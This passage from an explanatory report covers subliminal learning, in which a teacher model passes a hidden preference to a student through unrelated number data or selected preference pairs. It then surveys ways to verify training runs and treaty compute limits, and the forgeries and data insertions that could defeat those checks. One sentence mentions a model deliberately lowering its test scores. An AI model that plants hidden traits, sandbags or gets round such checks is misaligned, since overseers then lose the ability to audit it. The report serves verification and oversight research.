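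Averages over seeds describe a training procedure rather than the single model that a complaint is usually about. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out that when the starting weights and data order vary, part of the variation between models can't be attributed to the data. They therefore hold both fixed and ask how this particular model would have turned out with different data, which in principle has an exact answer.

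One method computes the influence function by working backwards through the entire training run, without the usual approximations. It was tested by removing random 1% subsets of the data and retraining. For an image classifier, its predicted losses had a correlation of 0.96 with the actual losses, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, the correlation was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing.

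These results are impressive, but they require the ability to replay the run and a training process that responds smoothly, so that reducing an example's weight twice as much has about twice the effect. Many standard training routines don't respond this way, although developers can often adjust them to. Accurate predictions for random 1% subsets also don't imply an accurate prediction for removing every copy of one false claim, which is a far less typical change to the data.

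### Traits carried by unrelated data

So far, an investigator could at least recognise a suspicious document by reading it. Subliminal learning removes that advantage. Cloud and colleagues, who first reported it in 2025, found that a model can pass on a preference through data that never mentions it. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the basic experiment:

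1. Researchers instruct a model, the teacher, to love a certain animal, such as owls.
2. They ask it to continue short lists of random-looking numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything besides numbers in the requested format.
4. They fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same base model, on the remaining answers.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal, even though it was fine-tuned only on numbers. The rate depends heavily on the kind of fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat 3% of the time when fine-tuning could change every weight freely, and 87% of the time when it trained only a small set of add-on weights that could change each layer in a single direction.

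In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded that the effect was a quirk of such add-on weights, which are usually trained with a method called LoRA. In their experiments, the effect was strongest for medium-sized add-ons and disappeared when they trained all the weights. Feng and colleagues dispute this conclusion. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each size, the smallest add-ons transferred the preference most, and larger ones also transferred it with penalties that kept the weights small. Training all the weights worked too, but needed orders of magnitude more data. These results make it hard to dismiss subliminal learning as an artefact, though it is clearly sensitive to training choices.

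A preference that a student model picks up from its teacher is also easy to miss. Nief and colleagues found that one student mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% when tested without a system prompt. Feng and colleagues found that some students gave a different answer when asked for their favourite animal but still mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday conversation.

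### Does the student need the same starting point?

Cloud and colleagues offered a theoretical explanation that depends on the student and teacher having the same starting weights. Under certain conditions, training such a student on the teacher's outputs moves it toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. In their tests, they found no transfer between models with different starting weights.

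Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested this with small Pythia models whose starting weights and data order could be varied separately. They compared each student with controls that had trained on numbers from an unbiased model:

| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
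| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The gain is the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of naming the animal. A shared start makes the effect much stronger but is not strictly necessary. Even in the last group, one student gained 61 points. But when students learned from the teacher's full list of next-word probabilities instead of its text, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage.

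Abilities can spread in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) had a Qwen model that was good at counting letters answer ordinary instructions, then trained another copy of the original model on the answers. That copy's accuracy at counting letters rose to as much as 59.8%, compared with 26.6% for a control. A Nemotron model trained on such answers reached 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control, although Nemotron reached 80.9% when trained directly on the task. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests why transfer between different models is weak. It argues that the student learns an internal direction representing the teacher's instructions, and that much of this direction is specific to one model.

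An investigator who finds an unexplained trait should therefore look first at data generated by the model's close relatives. The lineage tests described earlier could help identify those relatives.

### Why reading the data fails here

No single number sequence seems to carry the preference. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with artificial ones, drawing each number at random in proportion to how often the teacher began an answer with it. Training on these random lists produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. At least in Pythia, much of the transfer therefore comes from a slight imbalance in how often certain numbers appear across thousands of examples. This is an extreme case of the problem with the two web pages, because removing any one sequence would make almost no difference even though the sequences together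 produce the trait.

The data doesn't have to come from a biased model. Feng and colleagues also study logit-linear selection, which starts from an existing collection of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected. It keeps the pairs in which an instruction such as "you love owls" would most increase the teacher's leaning towards the preferred answer. Training on these pairs gives the student the bias. Someone could check where every answer came from and find nothing wrong, because the bias comes from the selection of pairs.

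In such cases, the weights can reveal more than the data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that identifies the hidden trait of nearly every student from the weights of that one student model. The method does not identify which training examples transmitted the trait.

Retraining can show that a dataset caused a behaviour even when nobody can see the cause in the data. In these experiments, the control students are trained on an unbiased model's numbers. If they don't acquire the preference and students trained on the biased teacher's numbers do, the dataset must be responsible. But the investigator has to suspect the right dataset first.

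### What an investigator can say

With only the weights, the investigator of the bridge error can show that further training on a certain page would make the wrong date more likely. But a page could have this effect even if it was never in the training data, so the effect isn't evidence that the page was the source.

With the weights and the data, the investigator can also confirm that the page was in the data and rank it against other pages as a possible cause. The ranking is a reasonable way to choose which pages to investigate, but it doesn't show that the model would have given the right date without the page. The two one-weight runs on the targets 1 and 3 had the same data and the same final weight, yet without the 3 they would have ended at different weights from each other.

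An investigator who can retrain the model can test that statement directly. If the retraining runs use new seeds, the result applies to the training procedure. For example, removing every page with the wrong date might reduce the error from 90% of runs to 5%. To draw the same conclusion about the actual chatbot, the investigator needs its original starting weights, data order and settings. Even then, the experiment shows only that the error depended on the removed pages as a group. This can be true even if removing any one page makes no difference, in which case no single page can be called the cause.

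## What records would make a training run checkable?

To find out what caused the chatbot's error about the bridge, the investigator needed the model's starting weights, data order and settings. The final weights rarely determine all of these, so the developer has to record them during training. But the developer may have reasons to falsify the records, and an outsider can't repeat every training run to check them. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that tried would need as much computing power for audits as all AI developers combined use. Researchers have therefore looked for records that someone can check with a small fraction of the computing power used in training.

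### Replaying parts of the run

Jia and colleagues introduced such a record in 2021 under the name proof-of-learning. They intended it for settling disputes over who trained a model and for checking the work of computers hired to do part of the training.

The developer saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, adds the other parts of the training record described earlier, and encrypts the result so that only the checker can read it. The developer then signs the record and publishes it with a timestamp. If the data is private, the record contains only fingerprints of the examples, and the developer later reveals whichever examples the checker asks for. The checker then takes these steps:

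1. Check the starting weights. If the developer says they were random, a statistical test compares each layer's values with the claimed distribution. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own record, and so on back to a random start.
2. Measure how far the weights moved between each checkpoint and the next.
3. For each pass through the data, replay the segments in which the weights moved furthest.
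4. Accept the record if every replay ends within a set distance of the logged checkpoint.

The distance in step 4 allows for rounding. Jia and colleagues suggest setting it in advance for each model and type of hardware, for example at the average size of a few updates.

Storage is the main burden on the developer. A checkpoint of a model with 1.61 billion weights in 32-bit format takes 6.4 gigabytes. If a run has 100,000 steps and the developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, the record takes about 6.4 terabytes, and more if it includes Adam's running averages. A checker who replays ten of the 1,000 segments between checkpoints repeats 1% of the training and needs to see 1% of the data. If training goes through the data ten times in different orders and the checker replays 1% of each pass, the checker sees about 9.6% of the data (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

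Proof-of-learning aims only to make faking a record take at least as much computation as training the model. It does not protect against a developer willing to use more than that to hide something. Researchers have also produced false records that passed the original checks when the settings were loose.

### The odds of catching a false segment

Later systems choose the segments to replay at random, so it is easy to calculate the chance of detection. Suppose a record has n segments, k of them are false, and the checker replays m. The first segment chosen is a true one with probability (n − k)/n, the second with probability (n − k − 1)/(n − 1) if the first was true, and so on. The chance of replaying at least one false segment is therefore

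Parts of a training run can be checked by rerunning them if the developer keeps regular checkpoints, the training code and settings, the random seeds, and the data in the order it was used. A checker can start from one checkpoint, repeat the recorded training, and compare the result with the next checkpoint, allowing for small numerical differences. Suppose the checkpoints divide the run into n segments, of which k are misreported. If the checker picks m different segments at random, the probability that at least one of them is misreported is 1 − [(n − k)/n × (n − k − 1)/(n − 1) × … × (n − k − m + 1)/(n − m + 1)].

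When n is much larger than m, this is close to 1 − (1 − k/n)^m. For a record with 1,000 segments, the exact formula gives these chances:

| Segments replayed | 1 false segment | 10 false segments | 50 false segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 40% |
| 100 | 10% | 65% | 99.6% |
| 300 | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |

The number of segments a checker needs to replay depends on the share that are false and, in a long run, hardly at all on the run's length. If 1% are false, replaying about 300 random segments gives a 95% chance of detection, whether the record has 100,000 segments or ten million. But sampling is a poor way to find a single false segment, because the chance of choosing it equals the share of the run that the checker replays.

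The formula assumes that replaying a false segment always exposes it. If replay exposes it only with probability r, for example because the tolerance is loose, the approximate formula becomes 1 − (1 − rk/n)^m. With 1% of segments false and 300 replays, lowering r from 1 to 0.5 reduces the chance of detection from 95% to 78%. The formula also assumes that the developer can't predict the sample, so the checker must draw it after the record is fixed.

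### Tying the run to its data

In 2023, Choi and colleagues set a harder goal, called proof-of-training-data. The record should show which data produced the model, even if the developer is willing to spend more on faking the record than on training the model. Different histories could lead to the same weights, so they take away most of the developer's freedom to choose the starting weights and the order of the data.

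They do this with a cryptographic fingerprint function, H. The developer fingerprints every example, joins the fingerprints together with a number r of its own choosing, and fingerprints the result:

seed = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(d_a), r).

A public generator then turns this seed into the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer can pick any 32-bit value for r, which allows repeated experiments on the same data. Changing one bit of any example gives a new seed, which produces unrelated starting weights and an unrelated data order.

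In the one-weight model, starting from 0, the targets 1 then 3 and the targets 3 then 2 both lead to a weight of 1.75. Under the new rule, a developer who trained on the first pair can't simply claim the second, because the fingerprints of 3 and 2 determine the starting weight and which target comes first. With so few examples, the developer could try values of r until one gave the order they wanted. But 20 examples have 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders and r has only 4.3 × 10⁹ possible values, so no value of r produces most of them. Choi and colleagues argue, but have not proved, that finding a second dataset that honestly leads to the same weights is infeasible for large datasets.

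The checker also needs evidence that the logged checkpoints came from training on the declared data. Replaying every segment would take too long, so Choi and colleagues use the same effect as Alice's order test, which is that a model's memorization of an example fades as training continues. They measure memorization by subtracting a checkpoint's loss on the example from its average loss on held-out text. This score should jump at the first checkpoint after the example's segment and then decline. A checker can look for this pattern at every checkpoint using only 1% of the data, because computing a loss takes much less work than a training step.

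The scores also put an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. By definition, a tenth of held-out texts fall in the lowest tenth of held-out scores for how much the model's memorization of a text increased. Skipped texts should score that low about as often, while texts the model has just trained on rarely should. If 3% of a segment's texts score that low, at most about 30% of the segment was skipped, because about a tenth of the skipped texts should be in that 3%. Choi and colleagues treat a high limit as a reason to replay the segment, because it doesn't prove that the developer skipped anything.

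When the checker replays a segment, the tolerance is relative to how far the weights moved. The checker divides the distance between the replayed and logged checkpoints by the average distance the weights moved in the original run and the replay. If that average is 10 units and the checkpoints are 0.1 units apart, the error is 1%.

### What the memory tests miss

Choi and colleagues tested these ideas mainly on GPT-2 with 124 million weights, trained on 8.8 billion tokens of web text with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined published Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. The memory pattern appeared in all of them and was clearer in the larger ones, although it seemed to weaken near the end of training, when the learning rate was low. The test for skipped data could detect a segment that left out 5% of its examples. The tests also detected checkpoints that training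 had not produced. Checking all the segments this way took about 1.3% as much computation as the original training, not counting any replays.

Undeclared additions are much harder to detect, because a checker can only test whether the model remembers data that the checker knows about. In one experiment, adding 50% more web text to a segment made no visible difference to the memory scores, but it did make the weights move unusually far in that segment. Adding 5% of computer code also made the weights move unusually far. A checker who noticed such a jump could replay the segment, but smaller additions may not cause a visible one. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method therefore can't yet detect copyright violations or small amounts of data inserted to give a model a hidden behaviour. This is a serious gap for the disputes over single books and articles discussed earlier.

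The method also works only if the checker can see the data, code and weights. The seed requires the developer to have the data before training starts, which rules out reinforcement learning, where a model learns from answers it produces during training. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning in the later stages of training.

### Replaying on different chips

A cloud company that trains models for customers will often use different chips from whoever checks its work. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for this situation. The customer publishes fingerprints of the starting model and data, along with the settings and the limits that the checkers will apply. The company trains the model, saves a checkpoint every s steps and publishes one fingerprint covering them all. Public randomness generated afterwards determines which intervals between checkpoints a committee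 of checkers will replay.

The committee starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of an interval and repeats the training steps. This gives it two versions of the weights at the end of the interval, its own and the company's. It computes the gradient at each version on the same batch and compares the two gradients entry by entry, rather than measuring the distance between the weights.

A single distance can't distinguish many small differences from one large one. The Euclidean distance is 10⁻⁶ whether a million entries each differ by 10⁻⁹ or one entry differs by 10⁻⁶ and the rest agree. Rounding tends to produce many small differences, while a deliberate change may affect only a few entries. The committee therefore sorts the differences by size and checks a series of percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, each against its own limit. To set these limits, Su and colleagues ran honest training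 on nine types of NVIDIA chip and one AMD chip, took the largest difference seen for each entry, and multiplied the resulting percentiles by three.

The tests of OVIG covered Qwen3-4B, the image classifier ResNet-152, the text classifier BERT-large and the image generator Stable Diffusion. In most of these tests, training changed only a small part of the model. Even without the factor of three, the limits rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. With that factor, limits set for one configuration wrongly rejected up to 1.1% of intervals in another. The check caught every tested case in which the company skipped part of a batch, reused an old gradient, secretly used lower precision or altered the input.

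Su and colleagues also simulated a company that knew the limits and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as it could without failing the check. With no check, this changed 86% of the targeted answers in Qwen3-4B. OVIG reduced the figure to zero, even with 2,000 steps between checkpoints. A proof-of-learning-style check on the distance between weights also reduced it to zero for single steps, but allowed all the changes at 2,000 steps. A version of the memory test had no effect, which is consistent with the gap Choi and colleagues had acknowledged.

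These results apply to the intervals that the committee replays. Su and colleagues suggest replaying 5% of them, or 25 of the 500 in a million-step run. The committee would then have a 93% chance of replaying at least one false interval if 50 were false, but only a 5% chance if one was. Replaying more intervals also raises the chance of rejecting honest work. At the worst error rate of 1.1% per interval, an honest company would fail a check of 25 intervals about 24% of the time, so the limits need to suit the run being checked.

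Su and colleagues use a deposit to deter the remaining cheating, which the company loses if any interval fails. In their example, the deposit must be about $493 if 5% of the run is checked, and about $2,436 if 1% is checked. This works on companies that want to get paid, but is less likely to deter anyone who values the hidden change more than the deposit.

They estimate that checking 5% of intervals with a committee of five adds 14.3% to the computation. The estimate is for a run that trains about 25 million of Qwen3-4B's weights, and it excludes the computation needed to set the limits. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces storage from 91 TiB to 46 GiB.

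### Checking while the model trains

Checking a training run on the original machine can avoid differences between chips. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026) describes a system that does this. A second program runs alongside the training program and writes a signed entry for every step. Each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so nobody can remove or change an entry without breaking the chain.

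Fingerprinting all the weights at every step would be slow, so the program computes a limited number of weighted sums of the weights and fingerprints those instead. For example, suppose a model has three weights a, b and c, and the entry records a + 2b + 4c. Changing any one weight changes the sum, so keeping it the same requires changing at least two. With more sums, keeping them all the same requires changing more weights than there are sums. This makes it hard to hide a small edit between steps.

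The program also replays about 1% of the steps shortly after they happen. It chooses them with a calculation that uses each step's entry, so the developer can't know in advance which steps will be replayed. The replay uses the same compiled code on the same hardware and is designed to repeat the step exactly, with no tolerance for differences between chips.

For each batch, the entry also contains fingerprints of every sequence of tokens of a fixed length. Someone with a copy of a novel can compute the fingerprints of its passages and look for them in the record. If they aren't there and the record is sound, the model did not train on those passages in that run. An outsider can make this check with only the weights and the record, and can check the full list of what went in if they also have the training data. None of the tests on finished weights described earlier can provide such evidence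 that a passage was not used in training. However, the fingerprints match only identical text, so the check would miss a paraphrase of the novel.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights. The system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11% for a 2-billion-weight model split between two GPUs. It almost always detected added, removed and substituted data when the amounts were large enough to matter by the standards of earlier research on poisoned data.

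In those tests, the altered data was spread evenly over the run. If each step has a 1% chance of being replayed, the chance of catching at least one of k altered steps is 1 − 0.99^k, which is 95% for 300 steps but only 1% for one. The detection rate for a given amount of altered data therefore depends on how many steps it is spread over.

The developer also controls the machine on which the checking program runs. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code to make it hard to copy or modify, and their security depends on nobody succeeding. Their formal guarantees assume a stronger cryptographic link, which would be slower, so the 19% overhead applies to the weaker version.

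### Reproducing every bit

Another approach is to predict the rounding errors exactly. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, does this for inference, the use of a finished model to produce outputs. Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI, found that popular inference software nearly always gives the same bits when the conditions are the same. Someone who wants to reproduce a result needs to know:

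- the type of chip;
- the exact weights, in the number format used;
- how the work was divided between chips;
- the software versions;
- how many requests the model processed together at each step.

Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates the rounding of four NVIDIA chips. For the main building blocks of Qwen3-4B, its results matched the real chips' bit for bit. A checker can therefore recompute a logged result and demand an exact match without owning the same chip. If the logged result has the wrong rounding errors, that suggests the developer used different hardware or software from what it declared.

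The checker can still work by recomputing a random sample of the records. If a developer has misreported 0.1% of its records, recomputing 3,200 gives a 96% chance of finding at least one misreported record. Cankaya estimates that recomputing 3,200 records a day for a large model, at an average of 6,000 tokens each, would take about three server processors. Recomputing 32,000 records a day, at 100,000 tokens each, would take about 275. The extra work of imitating the chips would multiply both processor counts by at least ten.

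Cankaya did not test training, which is harder to reproduce. Some gradient routines let parallel threads add their results to a shared total in whatever order they finish, which can vary between runs even on the same chip. Deterministic alternatives exist, and some leading developers already use them. Anyone can replay the whole OPEN-1B training run bit for bit on several makes of chip, so exact replay is possible if the developer plans for it from the start.

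### Proofs that hide the data

In most of these schemes, the checker sees some of the developer's data, weights or code. A zero-knowledge proof of training is a cryptographic method that lets a developer convince anyone that weights with a certain fingerprint came from running a declared training procedure on data with a certain fingerprint. The proof reveals nothing else, so the checker sees neither the weights nor the data.

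To build the proof, the developer translates each training step into a long list of equations in whole-number arithmetic. Whole numbers give the same sum in any order, so rounding noise disappears. But GPUs do not train models this way, so the proof describes a slightly different calculation from the one normal training performs.

These proofs take a lot of computation to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier system, Kaizen, took 882 seconds to prove a single training step for an image classifier with 10.1 million weights. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps would take 102 days. Checking takes only 0.13 seconds. Liu and Sharma report that another system, zkDL, needs less than a second per step for 10 million weights, but they still consider this family of methods too slow for practical use.

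Fine-tuning a small set of add-on weights is easier to prove, because most of the model stays fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step, depending on the size of the add-on, and a final proof of about 4 megabytes that a laptop can check in 0.2 seconds. The largest model used in such a proof so far seems to be OPT-13B, with 13 billion weights. A system called VeriLoRA proved one fine-tuning step on it in about 250 seconds.

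In Liang and colleagues' method, which also works with models of up to 13 billion weights, the developer publishes a fingerprint of the finished weights, the checker picks some test texts, and the developer proves what loss the model has on them. For the main operations, this takes only 131 seconds at 13 billion weights, however long the training was, because the proof leaves out the training history. Any two histories that lead to the same weights would give the same result.

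*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) describes a design for much larger runs. It cites an earlier estimate that proving everything would make training take about 500,000 times as much computation. At that rate, a one-day run would take about 1,400 years. The design proves only the steps a checker picks. The developer publishes fingerprints of the data, architecture and starting weights before training. During training, the developer adds fingerprints of intermediate results at every step, and a separate device records the traffic between computers. The proof would cover the rounded arithmetic the GPUs actually perform.

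For a model with 405 billion weights, they estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly because the developer would have to make the arithmetic repeatable. Producing the proofs would cost extra. No working version of the system exists. They list 13 unsolved problems and expect building one to take about three years. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token, as many of the largest models now do.

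Even with a flawless proof that it followed the declared procedure, a developer could have chosen the batches to suit its purposes. *zkUnlearner* points out this problem and proposes using publicly verifiable randomness to choose the batches. Because the data stays hidden, a proof that the developer used data with a certain fingerprint doesn't show that the data was lawful or harmless. Showing that would take a further proof or a trusted party to inspect the data.

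### What each method takes on trust

None of these methods removes the need for trust, but they place it in different people and things:

| Method | How it handles rounding | What the checker must trust | When the developer commits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | Fixed tolerance | That faking a record costs more than training | After training |
| Proof-of-training-data | Tolerance relative to how far the weights moved | That nobody finds a kind of false record the tests miss | Seed fixes the data before training; checkpoints follow afterwards |
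| OVIG | Measured limits on gradient differences | A majority of the committee, and the limits | Task before training; checkpoints after it, but before sampling |
| Training Witnesses | Same code on the same machine | The disguised program on the developer's machine | At every step |
| Bit-exact recomputation | Reproduces it exactly | The checker's model of each chip | When the developer logs each result |
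| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Whole-number arithmetic | The cryptography, and whoever chooses the batches | Before the proof, which may be after training |

A commitment here is a fingerprint of data or weights that the developer publishes at a known time, so that nobody can swap the data or weights later without detection. All the methods check only the run that the developer declares, so they can't reveal a separate, secret run.

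### Before or after the run

A developer who writes the record after training already knows the final weights. It can take as long as it likes to find a different history that leads to them, or close enough to pass, and show the checker only the attempt that worked. Such a record therefore shows that the developer could find a history that fits, and the earlier proofs and counts show that many can. In the one-weight model, anyone who knows that the weight ended at 1.75 can write down a suitable pair of targets in seconds.

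If the developer commits to the data, order and starting weights before it knows the final weights, it cannot choose a history to fit them. The declared history will then lead to the published model only if the developer followed it, or through a coincidence that is extremely unlikely in a large network. Similarly, Alice's order test is valid only if she fixed her order without looking at Bob's model.

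A timestamp shows only that a record existed by a certain date. The developer could have trained the model in secret months earlier, prepared a false history to match, and then published its "advance" commitment. Ruling this out requires the run to include something that nobody could have known earlier, such as a random number that the checker issues after the developer has committed to the data. If that number determines the starting weights and the order of the batches, the run can't have begun before the checker issued it. The commitment and the random number together place the run between two dates.

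The seed in proof-of-training-data provides part of this protection because it makes the starting weights depend on the data. But the seed uses no outside randomness, so it doesn't show when the run began. In OVIG, the public randomness arrives after training and determines only which intervals the committee replays. This prevents the company from altering its checkpoints after it learns which intervals were chosen, but it doesn't show when the training took place.

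Most existing models have no such commitments, and nobody can add them now. Their developers can still publish their logs, and outsiders can prove some of those logs wrong, as happened with the Pythia model whose documentation named the wrong version of its dataset. A late record that passes such a test is more credible, but the developer may have run the same test before publishing it.

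## What does this mean for treaties that limit AI training?

A company that falsifies a training record risks a lawsuit or a lost deposit, while a government doing the same to get around a treaty might gain a military advantage and could spend billions of dollars on the deception. Inspectors would also have to work inside that government's datacenters. How much they would need to know about a model's history depends on what the treaty limits.

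Many proposed limits concern the history itself. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for MIRI that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring, and could use only approved methods. Other possible limits concern the finished model, such as its size or its score on a test of dangerous skills. The final weights are much more useful for checking limits on the finished model:

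| Rule | Concerns | What the final weights can show |
|---|---|---|
| No run above a set amount of computation | History | The number of weights, but not how long training lasted |
| No training on certain data, such as code for cyberattacks | History | Sometimes that the data was used, but not reliably that it wasn't |
| Only approved training methods | History | Very little |
| Every model must descend from a declared run | History | Usually whether it inherited weights from a declared model, but not whether it learned from another model's outputs |
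| No more than a set number of weights | Finished model | The answer |
| No more than a set score on a test | Finished model | The score, but not the best score the model could get |
| Must refuse certain requests | Finished model | How it responds to the requests inspectors try |

The computation limit is the central rule in the draft treaty. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, which is below the limit. Training it on 25 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁴, which is above it. The number of weights is the same either way, so it doesn't show which run produced the model. Inspectors could guess from the model's abilities, but better training methods achieve the same abilities with less computation. Some computation also leaves no trace in the weights.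 Once the one-weight model has reached its target, another million steps don't move it, so no test of the weight could distinguish a legal run from an illegal one.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart consider a rule requiring developers to filter dangerous knowledge out of their training data. They expect filtering to be fairly easy but checking it to be harder. They also warn that advanced models may learn the knowledge without training on it directly. A country could then obey the rule and still end up with a dangerous model, so testing the finished model may serve the treaty's purpose better.

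For rules about the finished model, it doesn't matter that different training histories can lead to the same weights, because the same weights give the same model. But tests may miss what the model can do, especially if the developer or the model itself deliberately lowers its scores. MIRI wrote in a March 2026 summary that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. These rules also take effect only once the model exists, and by then, as Shavit pointed out in 2023, others can copy a forbidden model's weights undetectably. That is a strong reason to limit training too, even though limits on training are harder to check.

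### The only feasible record

Scher and Thiergart would check a rule about training history by having inspectors compare the operator's training record with pieces of the weights that individual chips saved during the run. The inspectors would then need proof that no other feasible record leads to those pieces. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of such a proof as medium and estimate that it would take one to three years of research, but they concede that it may be impossible.

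Taken literally, the requirement can't be met, because different records can lead to the same weights at every step. For example, two records can list the sequences within a batch in different orders. But the saved pieces still rule out many alternatives, because a false record has to match them at several points in training instead of only at the end.

To check compliance with a treaty rule, inspectors need every training record that the operator could feasibly produce to lead to the same conclusion about whether the operator followed the rule. They don't need to identify the whole training history, including details such as the order of the sequences within a batch. The evidence comes closer to this weaker standard for some rules than for others.

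The simplest false record for evading a computation limit is one that starts too late. An operator could present a run of 2 × 10²⁴ operations as four runs of 5 × 10²³, each starting from the weights where the last one ended. Every run would be under the limit, and every step would replay correctly. Scher and Thiergart would prevent this by requiring each run to start from random weights that inspectors can regenerate from a seed. The operator would then have to find a shorter run that starts from approved random weights and passes through the saved pieces. Nobody has shown how to do this for a realistic network or proved that it is impossible.

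The evidence is also fairly encouraging for rules about large amounts of data, because the whole-batch forgeries that Suliman and colleagues measured were easy to tell from honest errors. It is much weaker for small amounts, because honest rounding errors can hide the replacement of a single example, and the memory tests of Choi and colleagues can miss small undeclared additions. Exact replay would remove the rounding problem, but a treaty that bans a few dangerous documents would still need evidence from outside the weights, such as a log of what entered the datacenter.

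The forgery measurements also come from small networks, so applying them to a treaty means assuming that forgery doesn't become easier in models that are thousands of times larger.

### Snapshots from the chips

The scheme of matching records to weights saved by the chips comes from *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which Shavit published in 2023. It has three parts:

- Software built into each chip copies the weights in its memory at random times, on average once every ten days, and stores a fingerprint of the copy.
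- The operator keeps a training record for every model and must use it to explain each fingerprint.
- Governments track chips from the factory onwards, so inspectors know which chips an operator has and can choose some at random.

The copies have to be made at random times because an operator who could predict the times could load innocent weights just before each copy. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy contains only part of it. An inspector can learn almost nothing from that part alone, not even how many other parts there are. The part is useful because the operator has to produce a record that leads to it. Shavit considered it "plausible" that a second valid record would be very difficult to find. The scheme depends on this unproved assumption.

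Inspectors only need to find one chip that took part in a forbidden run. Shavit estimated that, with ten million chips worldwide, it would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

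A lower limit requires more inspections. For the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations, the same formula gives about 2.3 million inspections a year, which would take about 2,300 inspectors. These numbers also grow in proportion to the computing power of all the world's chips. Shavit's scheme would have to exempt some chips, because many already sold lacked the necessary security features and there was no straightforward way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling.

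### Evidence from outside the weights

Later proposals rely less on explaining saved weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside the chips. Two use separate devices: taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power. The other three depend on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, and using several would compensate for the weaknesses of each.

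The layers that depend on people can reveal facts that the weights don't preserve. An engineer who watched a colleague load a forbidden dataset can report it even if the dataset had no measurable effect on the model. These layers need little new technology, but how well they work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

Another large study, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025), makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that countries can split training between many small datacenters with little loss of efficiency. One of its schemes would put simple monitoring hardware in every datacenter and build a separate datacenter, checked by both sides, to analyse the secret data and release only the conclusions.

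Building chips that rival governments both trust may be extremely difficult, because a manufacturer can hide a backdoor without changing a chip's visible layout. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, MIRI working paper, June 2026) therefore proposes that each side use its own computers. Both sides would have to trust only a set of simple optical parts, such as fibres that split a beam of light, which either side can inspect under a microscope.

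### One inspection from start to finish

The working paper follows a single chatbot request through this system. Suppose country A operates the datacenter and country B checks it.

1. The request enters and the reply leaves through a monitored cable. A tap on the cable fingerprints all the traffic without interpreting it.
2. A splitter sends the fingerprints to both countries. A recomputes them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that B's tap isn't sending out anything else.
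3. A stores the traffic and declares what it was, for example a certain model's reply to a certain request.
4. Later, B picks some fingerprints at random and asks A to account for them.
5. A takes the matching traffic, its declaration and the details needed for recomputation into an isolated room inside its own facility. The room contains computers from both countries.
6. Each country's computer checks the traffic against the fingerprints and runs the declared model again to see whether it gives the same reply.
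7. Each computer then checks the rules, such as whether the model was on the approved list and whether the chips were running a model or training one.
8. The computers compare verdicts. If they agree, the result goes to both countries, and if all is well it need not reveal anything about the request itself.

A fails outright if it can't produce traffic that matches a fingerprint. If the recomputed reply is different, either A's declaration was false or something malfunctioned. If the two computers disagree, no result leaves the room. Cankaya leaves open how the countries would investigate the last two outcomes. This is a serious gap, because a cheater could blame a faulty chip, but a treaty that treats every fault as cheating would soon collapse.

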